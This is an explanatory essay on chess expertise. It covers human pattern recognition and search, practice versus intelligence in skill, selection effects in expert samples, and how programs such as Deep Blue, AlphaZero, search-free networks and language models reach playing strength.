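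Strong players may still search better than weak ones, despite De Groot's result. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022), in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, note that critics have objected to De Groot's small sample, statistics and choice of players. His positions may also have been too easy to require much calculation. Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar (2025), in *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, describe a later experiment in which three players of different strengths studied three complicated positions, and the stronger players searched more deeply.

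However, depth does not keep increasing with strength. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an article on Chess.com, reports that in tactical positions, masters rated 2200 looked at 52 positions on average and reached a maximum depth of 5.1 moves. International masters and grandmasters, who are stronger, looked at 23 positions with an average depth of 3.6 moves. The depths are not quite comparable, because one is a maximum and the other an average, but the number of positions fell by more than half. Both numbers are far below the millions of positions that a chess program can examine.

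Fast games offer another way to separate recognition from search, because players with little time to think have to rely mostly on recognition. Time limits do impair masters' play somewhat, although *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* concludes from fast games and simultaneous displays that they do not. When Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, his results were about 100 rating points below his usual level. By the Elo formula, a player 100 points weaker than his opponent should score about 0.36 per game. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst also found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. Even at his reduced level, Kasparov was stronger than nearly every other grandmaster, so he must have owed most of his strength to what he could see quickly.

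### Eighty digits

Chess masters have usually played for years before a psychologist meets them, so nobody can observe from start to finish how they acquire their chunks. In 1978 William Chase and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson set out to observe a skill develop from the beginning. They recruited Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped for.

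An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. On the first day he managed seven, which is average. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in 1980 that he had reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice, a gain of about one digit every three hours. His best was 82 by the end of the study, which took 264 sessions over two years. The highest spans in earlier research had been around 20, mostly from experts in mental arithmetic.

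Faloon was a keen runner and began to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits did not make a plausible time, he often turned them into someone's age. He then arranged the groups in a fixed order, with smaller groups inside larger ones, so that he knew where to look for each when repeating the string. Chase and Ericsson call this arrangement a retrieval structure, and it was one of the sources of the later idea of templates. With practice, Faloon also became faster at coding and retrieving the digits. The researchers taught the system to a second student, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions.

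After Faloon had practiced for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six. He had not enlarged his short-term memory, and his knowledge of running times did not help him remember a string of consonants.

Some psychologists had treated memory span as a basic measure of intelligence. Faloon's score would have risen more than tenfold in two years on a digit test but would hardly have changed on a letter test. He had become extraordinarily good at learning new strings of digits, so even the ability to learn can be a narrow skill acquired by practice.

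### Whether training helps with anything else

In psychology, near transfer means that training in one activity improves a closely related one, as when learning to drive one car helps with driving another. Far transfer means that training improves something only loosely related, as it would if chess lessons improved a student's mathematics. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on how much two activities have in common, and Faloon's experience with letters fits this well.

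*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. But chess need not be the cause, because people who already reason well may be more likely to take up the game and do well at it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to teach some people chess and compare them with others.

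Sala and Gobet pooled such studies of children and young adolescents in separate meta-analyses for chess, music and working-memory training (exercises in holding and using information for a short time). All three appeared to help. Children who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on tests of schoolwork and cognitive ability, enough to move an average child ahead of about 63% of those without lessons. The gains were 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

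Most of the benefit disappears when studies use a better comparison group. In many studies, the comparison group just carried on with normal school. With such a passive control group, researchers cannot tell whether the children gained from chess itself or from having a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and adults who expected them to improve. An active control group does some other new activity, so it has the same advantages without the chess.

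| Training | Gain over passive control groups | Gain over active control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Both gains over active control groups are too small to distinguish from zero. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.44 standard deviations, even against active controls. For chess, Sala and Gobet found only one study with an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

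*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 233 Italian schoolchildren had 25 hours of chess lessons, 25 hours of checkers lessons or only their normal classes. After adjustment for earlier scores and age, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83, with no statistically significant difference. In the second, with 52 children, lessons in chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science. The chess group again did no better than children who kept their normal lessons. Sala and Gobet also cite an English trial with nearly 4,000 pupils, which found no benefit in mathematics, science or literacy a year after the chess lessons ended. That trial had only a passive control group, which would have made it hard to attribute a gain to chess itself,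 but this matters less because it found no gain.

These experiments gave children 25 or 30 hours of lessons, which is too little to make anyone a master, so they can't rule out some wider benefit from years of serious play. The evidence from people with long training is weaker, because it compares experts with others without controlling who becomes an expert, but it is consistent with the experiments' results. In a 1927 study that Gobet and Simon describe, leading chess masters did better than other people on tests with chess material but no better on tests without it. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age and education. The experts were better at remembering structured mathematical material and more creative in mathematics, but no more creative in general.

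High competence can rest on knowledge that helps little elsewhere. A grandmaster's rating is good evidence that the player knows a huge number of chess patterns, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the player would learn law or Greek. Within chess, this knowledge makes learning easier, since a master who studies a new opening already knows most of the patterns in it. A psychologist who measured learning ability with real chess positions would conclude that masters are extraordinary learners, but would find them only slightly better than other people if the pieces were placed at random.

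## How ability and practice combine in chess players

A high chess rating is weak evidence that a player would learn law or Greek quickly. It could still be good evidence that the player learned chess quickly, depending on why ratings differ. If nearly all the difference comes from practice, two players with the same rating should have practiced for a similar number of hours. If ability matters as well, one player may have needed three years to reach 2000 and another fifteen, and nobody could tell from their ratings who learned faster.

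### The deliberate-practice view

K. Anders Ericsson, who had helped raise Steve Faloon's memory span from seven digits to more than 80, became the best-known advocate of the view that skill comes from practice. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study in which violinists and pianists estimated how much they had practised since childhood. The most accomplished recalled practising alone for about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished.

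The three psychologists counted only hours of deliberate practice at an instrument, which they distinguished from play and from work, such as paid concerts and competitions. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, quote their definition of deliberate practice as a "highly structured activity, the explicit goal of which is to improve ...". A chess player practises deliberately by covering up a grandmaster's moves, choosing a move and then comparing it with the grandmaster's. Quick games enjoyed in a café count as play, even if the player keeps them up for many years.

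Ericsson and his colleagues thought that expert performance required deliberate practice, and that differences in the amount of it could largely explain the different levels people finally reach. They saw no need to assume a rare inborn talent, except where body size matters. Ericsson also suspected that many apparent aptitudes came from practice that others hadn't noticed. For example, a child who seems to pick up chess quickly may have an older sister who explains every mistake. If he was right, how fast people improve depends mostly on what they do in each hour, and healthy people differ little in learning ability.

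Everyone in this debate accepts that practice makes a player better. They disagree about why some players are better than others, and Hambrick and colleagues point out that the benefit of practice to each player does not settle how much it explains those differences. The invented players A and B from the earlier example both improve with every hour of practice, but B would have a rating of about 2320 after 2,000 hours, while A would have only 2200 after 10,000. In a club of such players, those who had practised most could even have the lowest ratings.

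### How much of the difference practice explains

Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires how many hours they had spent studying chess, alone and with others. The correlation between hours and rating was 0.42. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variance in ratings (a measure of how widely they differ) that practice accounted for, which was about 18%. The other 82% reflects everything else, including errors of measurement.

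The players who became masters needed very different amounts of practice. The quickest reported 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. These figures are the closest thing in the chess literature to a measure of learning efficiency in hours, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that equal skill requires roughly equal practice. The gap might be wider if it included people who practised for 20,000 hours and never became masters.

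However, the figures depend on people's memories. Someone who practised for 10 hours a week but recalls 15 will overstate a decade's practice by 2,600 hours. When researchers ask experts the same question twice, their answers usually correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8, which shows that people are fairly consistent, but they may be repeating the same mistake. The highest and lowest reports in any sample are also likely to contain the largest errors. Even if the quickest master had forgotten a third of their real total and the slowest had overstated theirs by half, the slowest would still have needed about three and a half times as many hours.

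Random errors in how people recall their hours of practice make the correlation between practice and skill look weaker than it is. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how consistent the answers are. In six studies of chess, the average correlation was 0.49, which means practice explained about 24% of the variance in skill. Hambrick and his colleagues raised this to 34% after correction. They later pooled 88 studies from many fields and found that deliberate practice explained 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music and 20% in sport, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions. The effects in games and music are substantial, but they account for well under half of the variance.

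Ericsson replied that 87 of the 88 studies did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. His objection was reasonable in principle, because a total that mixes good practice with bad will understate the effect of good practice. Neil Charness and colleagues surveyed over 230 expert chess players and found that time spent practising alone predicted their ratings, while adding time spent playing games did not improve the prediction.

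But Hambrick and colleagues found that Ericsson had earlier cited several of the rejected studies, including some of his own, to support his view. He had called one of the rejected chess studies the most compelling evidence of its kind. His definition had also changed between articles, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing performers to design it themselves.

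The disagreement matters for learning ability because the stricter definition of "practice" can make the two hard to tell apart. If two players study the same book for 100 hours each and one gains twice as much, a defender of Ericsson can say that the quicker player must have concentrated harder or analysed mistakes better. That may be true, but researchers can't distinguish better practice from greater learning ability unless they can measure the quality of practice without looking at the results.

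### Magnus Carlsen

Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, later tested the theory by comparing the world's best player, the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, with the next ten players in the world rankings of June 2014. Carlsen was 23 and had a rating of 2881, about 100 points above their average, so he could expect to score about 0.64 points a game against them. He had been playing for 18 years, compared with an average of 24.6 years for the other ten.

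If skill always rose with practice, and all these players trained equally hard each year, Carlsen should have been weaker than most of them. Counting his years from the age of five, when he learned the rules, made the comparison more favourable to Ericsson's theory, because he did not start practising seriously until he was eight.

Gobet and Ereku considered three objections. Better books and computers help young players improve faster, but Carlsen's rivals had them too. Youth might be an advantage in itself, but six of the eleven players were 30 or older. Carlsen might also have trained more intensely, but they thought this unlikely because he said in an interview that he only did the kinds of training he enjoyed. This last answer is weak, because a player who enjoys training can still do a lot of it.

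Years of play are a poor measure of hours of practice, and comparing players by rating gain per year makes older players look like slow learners. Viswanathan Anand, the former world champion, had played for 38 years at age 44, but nobody expects a player to keep gaining points for that long. It is fairer to compare Carlsen with the four rivals who had played for 16 to 19 years. Their ratings averaged 2775, so he was still 106 points ahead. He had gained more points per year than they had, but without their training records it's impossible to know whether he had gained more per hour.

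Some evidence suggests that Carlsen learned quickly outside chess. According to a biography, at five he knew the area, population, flag and capital of every country. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that his peak rating of 2882, from May 2014, remains the highest any human player has reached. But researchers choose the best player in the world as a case because he is extreme, and such a player has probably been fortunate in everything that matters, including ability, coaching and hours. Carlsen's career counts against the claim that only practice matters, but it can't show how much ability contributes in ordinary players.

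### Intelligence and chess skill

For a long time, researchers mostly found no link between intelligence and chess skill. In 1927 three Russian psychologists tested eight grandmasters and found no difference between them and adults who did not play. Later studies of 25, 27 and 47 players also found no reliable link between intelligence test scores and chess skill. These samples were too small to provide strong evidence either way. If the true correlation is about 0.24, a study of 25 players will fail to detect it about four times in five.

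In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled 19 studies with about 1,800 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill. This corresponds to about 6% of the variance, so the link is real but small. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was around 0.3 in young players and only around 0.1 in adults. Sala and Gobet list fluid intelligence, processing speed, short-term and working memory, and knowledge acquired through experience as the abilities related to chess skill. The university's announcement, which PsyPost carried as *Study links chess skill with numerical, visuospatial and verbal intelligence* (2016), described the result as some of the most conclusive evidence so far.

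Most studies measured either intelligence or practice, but not both. In *Does chess need intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2006) measured both in 57 children from four school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. On average, the children were about eleven years old, had played for about four years and had an IQ of 122. They took four parts of a standard intelligence test and a 55-question test on chess rules and tactics.

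The researchers also measured practice with unusual care. They interviewed the children, sent questionnaires to the parents and had the children keep diaries for about half a year. Afterwards, the children estimated how much time they had spent on chess during that period. Their estimates correlated almost perfectly with the diaries, at 0.99 and 0.98 for the two school terms covered, but keeping a diary probably helped them remember. For the years before the study, the children's estimates correlated with their parents' at 0.71.

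In the whole group, the chess test correlated with practice at 0.90 and with IQ at 0.55. Age and sex together accounted for 43% of the variance in test scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. IQ still made a small difference among children with equal practice. Practice here means hours spent on chess of any kind, mostly games at the club, so Ericsson would not have called it deliberate practice.

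The result was very different for the 23 strongest players, all boys who regularly competed. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and they had typically played for about 630 hours instead of 80. Yet among these boys the correlation between IQ and chess rating was −0.51, meaning that those with lower IQs tended to be the better players.

With only 23 boys, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.1. The correlation was much weaker on the researchers' own chess test, at −0.21, and could easily have been due to chance. But the boys showed no sign of the positive link found in the full group.

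### How selection can hide or reverse a link

Selection can produce such a result even when ability helps every player. Imagine nine children, one for each combination of three levels of ability and three levels of practice. Suppose that their ratings follow this rule:

rating = 1000 + 50 × ability + 150 × practice

A coach forms a squad from the six of the nine children whose levels of ability and practice add up to at least four. The squad includes a very able child who has hardly practised and a child of low ability who has practised a great deal.

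| Level of ability | Average rating, all nine children | Average rating, squad of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1350 | 1500 |
| 2 | 1400 | 1475 |
| 3 | 1450 | 1450 |

Average ratings rise with ability among all nine children but fall with ability within the squad. The only child of low ability in the squad is the one who practised most, while the able children in it include one who has barely started. An observer who saw only the squad might conclude that ability lowers ratings, although one more level of ability adds 50 points to any child's rating.

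If the coach had taken the five children with the highest ratings, the correlation between ability and rating would have dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 but stayed positive. The correlation reverses only if selection gives ability more weight than the final rating does. This could happen in real clubs, where adults may encourage a bright child before the child has played much.

The boys in Oxfordshire fit this pattern. Children with higher IQs had practised more in the full group (a correlation of 0.44) but less among the 23 strongest players (−0.44). Once Bilalić and colleagues took practice into account, the negative effect of IQ on ratings was small and no longer statistically significant. Some boys of average intelligence had evidently reached a similar level to highly intelligent boys with more practice.

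Experts also tend to be alike, which weakens correlations in a simpler way. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it would predict little in a league where every player was between 200 and 202 centimetres tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the selected group's scores vary less than everyone's, the expected correlation is:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the selected group's standard deviation divided by the full group's. If r is 0.5 and the selected group varies half as much, r′ is about 0.28. The formula assumes that ability makes the same difference to skill in both groups.

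For the Oxfordshire children, the standard deviation of IQ was 16.7 in the full group and 12 among the strongest players, a ratio (u) of about 0.72. The narrower range alone should have reduced the correlation between IQ and the chess test from 0.55 to about 0.43, but the observed correlation among the strongest players was −0.21. The narrower range therefore explains only a little of the change, and the relation between intelligence and practice explains it better.

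These effects weaken evidence on both sides of the debate. Psychologists who doubt that intelligence matters have pointed to grandmasters with ordinary test scores. Hambrick and his colleagues, who doubt that practice explains everything, have pointed out that it accounts for only 1% of the differences among elite athletes. In both cases, people who lacked the intelligence or the practice may have dropped out years before the studies. Hambrick and his colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Ericsson himself claimed that practice still separates performers at the elite level.

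### Practice that is worth more to some players

So far, ability and practice have appeared as two separate contributions to a rating. They may also interact, meaning that the benefit of one depends on the amount of the other. The invented players illustrate the difference. At equal practice, C, the shogi expert, keeps the same lead over A throughout, while B's lead over A grows. One equation covers A and B:

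rating = 1000 + 300·log10(hours) + 100·g·log10(hours)

Here g is learning ability, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The last term is the interaction, because it multiplies ability by practice. It is zero after one hour, so ability makes no difference yet.

When ability and practice interact, asking what share of skill is due to each no longer makes sense. If players behave like A and B, ability would explain almost none of the differences in rating among beginners but all of them among veterans with equal practice, even though each player's ability stays the same.

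Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, examined whether intelligence and practice interact in the careers of 90 Austrian players, using their ratings from 1994 to 2016, the number of tournament games they played and their intelligence test results. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and kept their skill better in old age. Hess, in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, reports that practice alone explained 34% of the variance in ratings, intelligence alone 5%, and a model combining them 47%. That model also included age, so the increase doesn't measure the interaction alone.

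This intelligence score was mainly numerical. In an announcement from the University of Graz, Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, suggested that players with greater numerical intelligence are better at calculating different moves, while visual-spatial thinking hardly matters. The Oxfordshire results support the point about visual-spatial thinking. Of the four parts of the intelligence test, the one in which children copied patterns with coloured blocks was the worst predictor of chess skill.

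This is the most direct evidence that some players learn chess faster than others from the same experience, but it has serious weaknesses. Wiesend (2022), in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, notes that the players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, although their ratings covered 22 years and fluid intelligence declines with age. Tournament games also served as the measure of all practice, including study at home. If the more intelligent players studied more between tournaments, they would seem to learn more from each game than they really did.

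The recruitment method may also have distorted the results. Grabner and his colleagues recruited players through chess clubs and tournaments by offering them information about their intelligence and personality. Ericsson objected in 2014 that highly respected players with high IQs might have been especially keen to take part, which would create a link between IQ and rating in the sample. Wiesend found two clusters of numerical scores, around 98 and 126, and thought they confirmed Ericsson's suspicion. The clusters do suggest an unusual sample, but players with the highest scores had ratings from far below average to master level, so the volunteers were not simply strong players with high IQs.

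Wiesend's main criticism is that the analysis treated each player's roughly 20 ratings as if they came from different people. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there were only 90 intelligence scores. Wiesend applied the same kind of model to 90 German players. At first, playing more games seemed to help players throughout life. When he gave each player an individual curve, the benefit remained moderate in youth but disappeared in adulthood. Strong adults played more, but the extra games did not appear to make them stronger. The German data did not include intelligence scores, so he could not test whether more intelligent players gain more from practice.

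Success may therefore lead to practice as well as result from it. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that bright children win more at first, enjoy the game more and so spend more time on it, while children who lag behind give up. In Cattell's investment theory, people similarly develop skill in areas that suit their ability and interests. In such cases, some of the effect of ability will appear in the data as an effect of practice, because ability is part of why the player practised.

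### Child stars and adult champions

Early results do not seem to reveal learning ability clearly, because most of the best adult chess players were not among the very best as children. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed evidence on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess. They report that the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults later on are nearly 90% different people, and that the figure for international athletes is similar.

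Star children seem to succeed more often than the one in ten that "nearly 90% different" suggests. Among athletes, 18% of those who competed internationally as juniors did so again as adults, and 28% of the international adults had done so as juniors. These figures give a difference of about 88% if the calculation counts everyone who belonged to either group. By the same method, two lists of ten players that share two names are nearly 90% different.

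Two in ten is a high proportion, considering how many children play in tournaments and how few adults reach the world's top ten. Children on a list of the best under-14 players are far more likely than others to get there. The list is still a poor way to identify future champions, because most of them will come from the far larger number of children who were not on it.

Güllich and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level tended to have performed worse when young than those just below them. The top performers had also done less practice in their own discipline and more in others, and had progressed more slowly at first. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that trying several disciplines helps people find the one that suits them or makes them better at learning later.

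The geneticist Michel Nivard replied that selection could produce the negative link on its own. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes his argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that looking only at the elite reverses the relation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes the same case about predictors of exceptional performance in general. The imaginary chess squad shows that such a reversal is possible but depends on how people enter the group. Sports academies that keep early stars for years could easily create it. Until researchers have ruled out selection as the explanation, parents have no good reason to slow a talented child down.

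The finding that many champions were not child stars fits other evidence about how chess players improve. *Playing off the curve* compared players' ratings over ten years with the standard learning curves, in which the largest gains come first. Many players improved substantially only after their first years of tournaments. A teacher who judged their learning ability from those years would have underestimated it.

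### What a rating reveals about learning ability

A chess rating alone is very weak evidence of how fast someone learns. With a correlation of 0.24 between rating and IQ, a player rated one standard deviation above average can be expected to score only about 3.6 IQ points higher than the average player. The expected difference is smaller among adults, and IQ is itself an imperfect measure of learning ability.

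Occasionally a rating is poor evidence of competence. Howard describes Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who reached 2789 on the American list in 1997, the second-highest rating in the country. He had organised many events among a very small group of low-rated prisoners, which quickly gained him hundreds of points. A writer who examined his games estimated his real strength at 2300 or less.

A chess player's rating is much more informative about learning ability when combined with the hours of practice the player needed to reach it. Total hours can mislead, because players may keep practising after their ratings stop rising. Howard averaged the careers of 223 future grandmasters who had entered the international list by the age of 12, and found that their ratings rose quickly and then levelled off. The Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin played a record 5,316 rated games, and for most of them his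 rating moved up and down within a range. Dividing his rating by his number of games would make him look like a slower learner every year, although his later games contain no information about how quickly he had learned before.

Suppose that two players kept reliable diaries, and that one reached a rating of 2000 after 2,000 hours of practice and the other after 6,000. The first player's learning efficiency, measured in hours, was three times as high, whatever the cause. Concluding that the first player has greater learning ability would also require knowing that both began with similar knowledge, at similar ages, and had equally good teachers and study methods. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to learning chess.

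## How chess programs become strong

Two chess players with the same rating may have needed very different amounts of practice. Chess programs differ even more, because a program can be strong without having learned anything from its own games. The table compares three programs that reached a high level in different ways.

| Program | Source of its chess knowledge | Search during play |
|---|---|---|
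| Deep Blue, 1997 | Engineers, grandmasters and chess books | About 200 million positions a second |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 44 million games against itself | About 80,000 positions a second |
| A network without search, 2024 | 15 billion move scores from another program | None |

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. By one rough estimate, a person examines about two positions a second, so Deep Blue examined 100 million times as many as Kasparov.

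Programs of this kind judge a position by adding up its features:

score = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + w₃·φ₃ + …

Each φ measures one feature, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Deep Blue's designers tried to include every feature they could find in chess books. They added others to deal with mistakes computers were known to make.

The program then searches for the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's best replies. Suppose Black's best reply to White's first option leaves White 0.3 of a pawn ahead. If the program then finds a reply to White's second option that leaves White half a pawn behind, it can drop that option without examining Black's other replies, because the option is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work without changing the choice of move.

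Engineers made Deep Blue stronger; it did not learn to play by itself. Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, and they improved the machine before it beat him a year later. They even designed the chips so that they could attach extra circuits if they found new weaknesses. Deep Blue's victory is therefore good evidence of how well IBM's team could learn about computer chess, but it is no evidence that the machine could learn.

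### AlphaZero's training loop

DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from expert human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended this method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

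AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, a prediction of the game's result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search uses that value to update its view of the earlier moves. The share of simulations that went through each possible move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
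2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends.
3. **Result.** The rules of chess determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Update.** A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss l:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages very large weights, and c controls how strongly.

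For example, a position might have two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.2, but 480 of the 800 simulations go through A, so π for A is 0.6. The second term is then 1.05, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network also gave A 0.6. If the network predicts a result of 0.1 and the player wins, the first term is 0.81. The update therefore raises the network's ratings of both A and the position. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it tends to find better moves, which the network then learns to imitate.

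AlphaZero's network learns to immediately suggest moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. Similarly, the gomoku players in the 1958 study came to recognise wins they had once had to work out. AlphaZero's network also learns from game results, without which it would be learning only from its own estimates.

AlphaZero started with some prior knowledge. Its designers gave it the complete rules of chess, a search procedure and a network suited to a square board, but no human games to learn from and no advice about good play.

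After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that then relied on handcrafted evaluation and fast search. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, although the programs ran on different hardware and the margin might have been different under other conditions. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, which searched far more selectively.

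AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people know about chess. Silver and colleagues found that it learned to play all 12 of the most common human openings during training. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could also detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity. The network acquired many of these concepts around the time its knowledge of openings was growing rapidly.

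AlphaZero's learning method is much more general than any of the networks it produced. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Whether AlphaZero is a general system therefore depends on whether "AlphaZero" means the learning method or a trained network.

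### Chess without search

AlphaZero still searches when it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without any explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one computer about 24 years.

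The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these scores. Their largest network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's replies.

This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. The gap of nearly 600 points shows that a rating depends on the pool of opponents as well as on the player.

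Memorising positions can't explain the network's strength, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. In a tournament between programs, however, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had scored its training moves was rated 2711. At those ratings, the network should average about 0.09 points a game against Stockfish.

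Later networks are stronger. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained on chess, based on its games against Stockfish at different levels. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero that plays at a near-superhuman level without search.

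A network like the one from 2024 gets its strength from search even though it doesn't search itself. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and training stored an approximation of the results in the network's weights. This is an efficient way to learn if a strong teacher already exists, but this method could not have produced the first strong player.

### What extra thinking adds

Some writers on AI have borrowed Cattell's terms to distinguish stored knowledge from thinking. They use "crystallized intelligence" for the performance a system achieves with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a network. They use "fluid intelligence" for the improvement it gains by using its full capacity for thought, which is its computing power and a procedure for using it.

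Researchers can measure the two separately in a chess program by turning off the search. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which has a similar design. The policy network gives probabilities for moves, and the value network predicts the result of the game. Their ratings come from a tournament between programs and are not comparable with human ratings.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Networks with search |
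|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating 693 points above that of its policy network alone, a lead that should give it an average of 0.98 points a game against that network. The gain over the value network was only 478 points, so the measured benefit of search depends on which network is used as the baseline.

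More stored knowledge can also make up for less search. Leela's value network alone was only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search. But the contributions of knowledge and search don't add together, because an untrained network provides little useful guidance for a search.

How a program uses its time also matters. The researchers ran Stockfish in two ways that each took about a second and a half per position. Its rating was 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and 2935 when it could divide the same total time among the moves in any proportion.

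Like fluid reasoning in people, search can improve performance without any lasting learning. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, so if the same difficult position comes up in another game, AlphaZero has to work out the answer again.

Comparisons of competence should also specify thinking time. A rating for AlphaZero means little without the number of simulations allowed per move. Similarly, a human player's rating may differ between blitz and slow games.

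### Language models

General-purpose language models learn chess mostly as a by-product of learning from text. In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played by continuing the written record of a game and reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. Other language models struggled even to make legal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark with ratings matched to those on Chess.com, only OpenAI's o3 outperformed the site's average player, rated about 611.

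The harness considerably affects such results. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave each model the current position and the record of earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. A model that made four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. This tests whether a model can keep track of the rules and the board as well as find good moves. Among the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325 and GPT-5.2 came fourth with 933. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so these ratings can't be compared with human ratings, but a model rated 392 higher than its opponent can still be expected to score about 0.9 points a game.

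By October 2026, general models were playing much better chess. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings on the Lichess scale from 32 games per model. They set the general models to reason at length before moving.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

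With so few games, an estimate could easily be wrong by 100 points. The comparison also omitted the newest general models, which may be stronger.

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a small language model, to play chess and explain its moves. They connected it to a Leela network so that it could use that network's internal representation of each position. An early version was rated 1782 with the Leela network and 514 without it, the same rating as a model that lost all 32 of its games.

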